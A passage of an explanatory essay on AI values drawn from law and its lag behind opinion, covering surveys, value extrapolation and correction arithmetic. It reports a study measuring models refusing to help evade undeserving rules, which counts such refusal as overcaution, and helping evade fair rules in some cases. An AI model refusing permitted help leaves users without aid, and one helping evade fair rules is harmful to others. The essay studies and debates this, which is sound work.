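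Pattison and colleagues put the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, testing some models both with and without extended reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 classified the answers without being told which model had written each one. An answer counted as help only if the user could act on it to get round the rule. Answers that offered only sympathy, general information or legal alternatives counted as refusals.

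By this measure, the models refused 75.4% of requests about undeserving rules. They helped with 24.6%, compared with 4.2% for fair rules, so they distinguished somewhat between the two. Grok-4 helped most often with requests about undeserving rules, at 58.0%, but it also helped users get round fair rules 33.5% of the time. The five GPT-5.4 configurations helped with at most 10.8% of requests about undeserving rules.

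The risk of harm explains some of the refusals. In 57.4% of the cases about rules that don't deserve to be followed, a useful answer would have required knowledge that could itself be harmful, for example about computer security. In the remaining cases, the models still refused 59.6% of the time.

Pattison and colleagues also report that 57.5% of all answers about undeserving rules engaged with the reason for disobeying. An answer counted if it treated whether to obey the rule as an open question, even if it went on to defend the rule. GPT-5.4 classified answers as engaging more often than the human reviewers did, so the true figure is probably lower. Answers that engaged with the reason were only slightly more likely to help than answers that didn't. Engagement appeared in 56.5% of refusals, which implies a rate of about 61% among the answers that helped.

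The study is weaker evidence about unjust laws than its headline figure suggests. Only 256 of the 1,290 cases, about a fifth, involve governments, and most of the others concern bodies such as employers, schools and housing associations. Breaking a landlord's rule may not be illegal. The cases are also artificial and deliberately clear, so they can't show how models handle laws that only some people consider unjust. The models only wrote advice, whereas an AI agent with access to someone's accounts could act on its judgment.

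Whether a 75.4% refusal rate is a failure also depends on what an AI ought to do. Pattison and colleagues regard refusing to help someone evade a rule that doesn't deserve to be followed as a failure of moral reasoning. Someone who wants AI systems to obey all valid law would object only to refusals where the rule had no legal force. Someone who wants lawful reform might be pleased with a model that referred the journalist to a press-freedom lawyer, but that answer would count as a refusal in the study.

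## Ways to correct for the delay

A developer who wants to learn from law without learning its outdated values could try to correct for the delay, but the right correction depends on the developer's aim. An AI built to match British public opinion in 1970 would have needed a correction towards support for hanging, whereas many people would say that an AI built to do what is right needed no correction.

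### Choosing a target

The best argument for aiming at present opinion is that the people who live with an AI's behaviour have the strongest claim to shape it. Developers can also check their work by asking people what they think. The main difficulty is that people can be cruel or badly informed. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that typical respondents in rich countries underestimate how many of the world's children are vaccinated and overestimate extreme poverty. Someone might oppose foreign aid because of such mistakes. People also say they want accuracy and honesty from an AI but tend to reward agreement when they rate its answers, so a developer has to decide which of these counts as their opinion.

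A developer could aim instead at what people would think after learning the facts and hearing the other side. This leaves authority with the public while removing mistakes that people would regret. But most people never deliberate about most questions, so the developer has to guess what they would conclude or rely on a small group, and whoever organises the group chooses the evidence it hears. Kazeev and Phan add that a negotiation among people with bad values may endorse those values. An assembly of white voters in Georgia in 1850 would probably have endorsed slavery, even if it were well run.

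The best reason to aim at critical morality is that only it would have condemned slavery regardless of the law and voters' opinions. But people don't agree on what it requires. If a company decides, it will be presenting its own moral opinions as critical morality.

Kazeev and Phan offer a partial answer by setting a fixed floor and leaving room for disagreement above it. They want an AI to be competent, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. By lawfulness they mean that an AI shouldn't help with bribery, fabricated evidence or other ways of escaping rules that bind everyone else. They don't claim that every statute is just. Like the human rights floor, this one settles some extreme cases but not the dispute over assisted dying, so a developer would still need another target for most questions on which law lags behind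 moral opinion.

### Weighting laws by age and expressive power

Nay suggests that newer laws may offer "fresher pulse checks" on what citizens think, and leaves open how to weight them. How much this would help depends on how legislators revise laws. Suppose a legislature revises a random tenth of its statutes each year to match current opinion. If opinion rises by 2 points a year, the average statute is ten years old and 20 points behind, as in the simple model of delay, but the newest statutes match current opinion. If a developer halved a statute's weight for every five years of its age, the weighted average would be about 8 points behind.

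Giving recent statutes more weight helps much less if new statutes also lag behind opinion, for instance because a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. In the smooth version of the model, the whole body of law moves a little each year and even its latest state is 20 points behind opinion, so ignoring everything older would not reduce the gap.

Age is also a crude guide to whether people still agree with a law. A murder statute may have stood for a century because nobody wants to change it, yet this method would give it almost no weight. It would give the most weight to laws on whatever legislators had just been arguing about, including bans that most people reject and the recent death penalty laws whose sponsors hoped to influence the Supreme Court.

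Nay therefore also wants to weight laws by expressive power, meaning how well they express citizens' current views. But to find out whether an area of law has fallen behind, a developer needs some other measure of those views. A developer who already has a good survey on the subject may not need to infer people's views from the law.

He suggests that research on fairness in machine learning could help. Engineers in that field change the training data, adjust the model during training, or adjust its predictions afterwards. A developer could similarly remove repealed statutes from the data, or add points to the AI's estimates on subjects where the law is slow to change. Someone would still have to decide how large the correction should be.

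### Following the spirit of the law

An AI could look past the wording of an old law to its purpose. Nay hopes that specialised legal AI systems will keep other AI agents to the spirit of the law, and Johnston finds that spirit in a legal system's core values.

Reading a rule by its purpose works well when its details are outdated but its purpose isn't. Suppose a 1950 statute requires shopkeepers to keep a paper ledger so that tax inspectors can check their sales. An AI that understood the purpose would see that a spreadsheet serves it too, though the shopkeeper might still have to keep the ledger until the legislature changed the rule.

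Following the spirit of a law can make things worse when the law's purpose is out of date. Connecticut banned contraceptives in 1879. If the legislators wanted to discourage sex they considered immoral, an AI faithful to that purpose would have disapproved of much that the ban never mentioned. The AI could instead have described the purpose more generally, as protecting family life, and concluded that contraception serves it. But the statute doesn't specify how general the description should be, so the AI's own moral views would probably influence the choice.

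Hernandez Delgado (2025) raises a similar objection in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critique of the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues. An AI that follows the letter of the law may find the nearest strategy that the wording fails to block, which is another case of Goodhart's law. To follow the spirit of the law, it has to infer the moral purpose behind the rule. Hernandez Delgado argues that this "collapses back into value alignment" and so brings back the disagreements that law was supposed to avoid.

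The objection overstates the problem for ordinary interpretation. An accountant can work out why a legislature passed a tax rule without deciding whether the tax is fair, and an AI could often do the same from committee reports and debates. But the objection is very strong against using the spirit of the law to correct for delay, because an AI can correct an outdated purpose only by replacing it with a better one from a source other than the old law.

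### Surveys and public deliberation

Developers can also ask people directly how an AI should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, used public input to write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals on a website. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

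The organisers did not simply pick the most popular statements. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and each statement's score was the product of its support in the two groups:

score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

A statement supported by 95% of one group and 40% of the other scores 0.38. One supported by 75% of each group scores 0.56, although its average support is only slightly higher. Multiplying the two groups' shares protects each group from the other. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, and a minority of 10% spread evenly across both groups could indeed lose every vote.

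In practice, however, statements needed a score of about 0.723, which takes just over 85% support in each group. Huang and colleagues chose this threshold so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's existing one, rather than deriving it from a theory of consensus. A threshold this high brings back delay. If support for a new moral view rises by 2 points a year in both groups, it takes about 17 years to get from 50% to 85%, and during that time a constitution based on even a new survey would leave out a view that most people hold.

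The organisers made many other choices that could affect the result. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, wrote 21 statements to start the voting, and removed duplicates and proposals they considered irrelevant. One proposal they removed as irrelevant was that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and did equally well at language and mathematics. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it followed the principles. Two years after the experiment, *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

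OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a more international survey, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts. A language model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed the Model Spec in response to some of these disagreements but not others.

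The 80% figure depends partly on how the ranking model interpreted the rules, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the result. Participants also had to be able to read English. OpenAI didn't ask them to approve the final changes, so it may have misunderstood what they wanted.

Neither project shows what people would think after discussion. Huang and colleagues distinguish methods that add up existing preferences from methods that let people weigh arguments together. Their own method falls in between, because participants read one another's proposals but didn't debate them. OpenAI asked people to judge each example separately, and says that capturing trade-offs or changes over time would require more context and time to deliberate.

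Citizens' assemblies come closer to correcting for the delay. In Ireland, 99 citizens heard evidence about abortion over several weekends in 2016 and 2017, and 64% of those voting recommended allowing it without restriction as to reasons. A year later, voters removed the constitutional ban by a similar margin. The assembly detected a change in public opinion that the European Court of Human Rights had declined to infer from polls in 2010. But the assembly took months to answer a few questions about one subject, and a chatbot receives thousands of moral questions a day.

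A survey also starts to go out of date as soon as it ends. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues more generally that no fixed specification of values can keep a highly capable AI aligned, partly because such systems create new situations that the specification doesn't fit. It accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's Model Spec as an evolving document, so a company could in principle repeat the survey every year. That would be much faster than repealing a statute, although survey participants have none of the authority of voters.

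### Extrapolating moral trends

Forecasting could in principle remove the delay altogether. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI could learn from the direction values have moved over nine centuries. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they trained a small and a large language model on text from that century. These 18 models stood in for people of the time. Each model's answers to questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews placed it on 19 scales.

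An AI then had to keep up with these simulated people's values from century to century, or predict the values of later centuries. In another task, the AI's answers also influenced the people it was learning from. The simplest method retrained the AI on each century's preferences without forecasting. First-order extrapolation continued the latest trend in a straight line, and second-order extrapolation also let the trend speed up or slow down.

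Suppose acceptance of some practice scores 30, 40 and 60 in three successive centuries. The straight line predicts 80 for the next century. The second-order method predicts 90, because the rise has been getting faster. For the century after that, it predicts 130, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100.

Straight-line extrapolation did not give the best result on any task. The highest score for anticipating future values, 31.7, came from a method that didn't forecast. The best straight-line method scored 31.3 and the best second-order method 30.1. These differences are small, and Qiu and colleagues call their results exploratory and far from conclusive.

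They also acknowledge that their simulated people reflected historical trends only weakly, and that nearly all the text was in English. The experiment moves in steps of a century, which is much too coarse for correcting a legal delay of ten or twenty years. Judging by the document counts and lengths they report, about two-thirds of the text came from a collection of legal documents, so some of the "human values" in the experiment may already have been behind the opinion of their day.

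Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but their scoring rewards an AI for being close to later values, which in effect treats later values as better. An AI in 1900 would have earned a high score for anticipating Prohibition if the test had ended in 1920.

Trends can also stop. If an AI in 2023 had extended the long rise in American support for same-sex marriage in a straight line, its forecast for 2026 would have been about 11 percentage points too high.

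A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. If millions of people hear from an AI that society is coming to accept a practice, some may accept it for that reason. Qiu and colleagues modelled a similar feedback loop in their later work on lock-in. An accurate forecast of opinion would therefore be weak evidence that the AI had understood moral progress.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

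In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a different kind of extrapolation, "coherent extrapolated volition". In the definition Johnston quotes, an AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that converged.

A trend forecast predicts what people will think, whatever the cause. Yudkowsky's target is what they would think under better conditions, so propaganda could move public opinion away from that target. The target has the appeal of deliberated opinion and some of the appeal of critical morality, because it could condemn what everyone now believes without relying on the developer's own moral theory.

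Nobody knows how to carry out this extrapolation or how to check it. A survey can't check it, because the people whose opinions it predicts would know more than anyone alive. If an AI reported that our better selves would approve of something that horrifies us, we could not easily tell whether it had made a moral discovery or malfunctioned.

It is also unclear how far people's wishes would converge. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) compares the process to John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", in which a person revises principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. It adds that people need not end up agreeing on everything. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity shares a hidden goal, and argues that people have their "own culture's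 thick and particularistic morality" instead. A Texan rancher and a Jain in Gujarat, for example, might never agree about killing cattle, however much they learned.

Johnston thinks law already provides a practical version of coherent extrapolated volition, since legal processes let people reason together and revise their values. Legislatures do this at their best, but the same kind of process produced the Fugitive Slave Act. And a law twenty years behind public opinion doesn't reflect what people want now, let alone what they would want if they knew more.

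### Combining law with a poll

Suppose a developer has chosen present opinion as the target and wants to estimate it on the scale from 0 to 100. Because of delay, an estimate based on the law is 20 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A poll is right on average, but sampling and wording give it a standard deviation of 8 points. The mean squared error (the average of the squared mistakes) is the squared bias plus the squared standard deviation, which is 20² + 3² = 409 for the law and 8² = 64 for the poll.

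If the two errors are independent and the developer gives the law a weight of w and the poll the rest, then:

mean squared error = 409w² + 64(1 − w)²

This reaches its minimum of about 55 when w is about 0.14. The law adds little, although it varies much less than the poll. The result changes greatly if the developer knows the delay and can add the missing 20 points to the law before combining it with the poll.

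| Estimate | Weight on law | Mean squared error | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law alone | 100% | 409 | 20.2 |
| Poll alone | 0% | 64 | 8.0 |
| Law and poll | 14% | 55 | 7.4 |
| Law with delay known and removed, and poll | 88% | 8 | 2.8 |
| Law with a correction uncertain by 8 points, and poll | 47% | 34 | 5.8 |

Nearly all the gain comes from knowing the delay. If the correction is uncertain, the developer would do slightly better by ignoring the law and paying for a second, independent poll of the same quality, since averaging the two polls would give 32.

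If opinion rises by 2 points a year, an uncertainty of 8 points means knowing the delay to within about four years, which is optimistic. If the uncertainty is ten years, or 20 points, the error of the combination returns to 55 and the correction gains nothing.

The delay is hardest to estimate while a moral change is still under way, which is when a developer most needs the estimate. It can't be measured until the law changes, so the developer has to estimate it from completed reforms. These are mostly the successful cases, and their delays differ by decades. Opinion may also stall or reverse. Even a long-standing gap between law and opinion may not be a delay, because citizens may not want the law to enforce their moral beliefs.

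Correcting for the delay can also shift the estimate of public opinion in the wrong direction. A developer in 1970 who assumed that British law lagged behind opinion would have wrongly concluded that the public opposed hanging even more than Parliament did. The Supreme Court's reliance on the direction of new laws has the same weakness, because a trend in legislation may be leading opinion or moving away from it.

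Law and polls are not independent sources either. Legislators read polls, new laws change what people believe or are willing to admit, and pollsters mostly ask about issues that legislators and courts are already disputing. If the errors in the last row of the table had a correlation of 0.5, the mean squared error would be about 51 instead of 34.

The developer can also create this dependence by accident. Suppose a poll puts opinion at 70 and the law stands at 45. If the developer treats the 25-point difference as the law's delay and adds it to the law, the corrected figure is 70. It matches the poll only because it was calculated from the poll, so it contains all the poll's errors and can't confirm the result. To avoid this, the developer would have to estimate the delay from older polls or from other places, and assume that it still applied.
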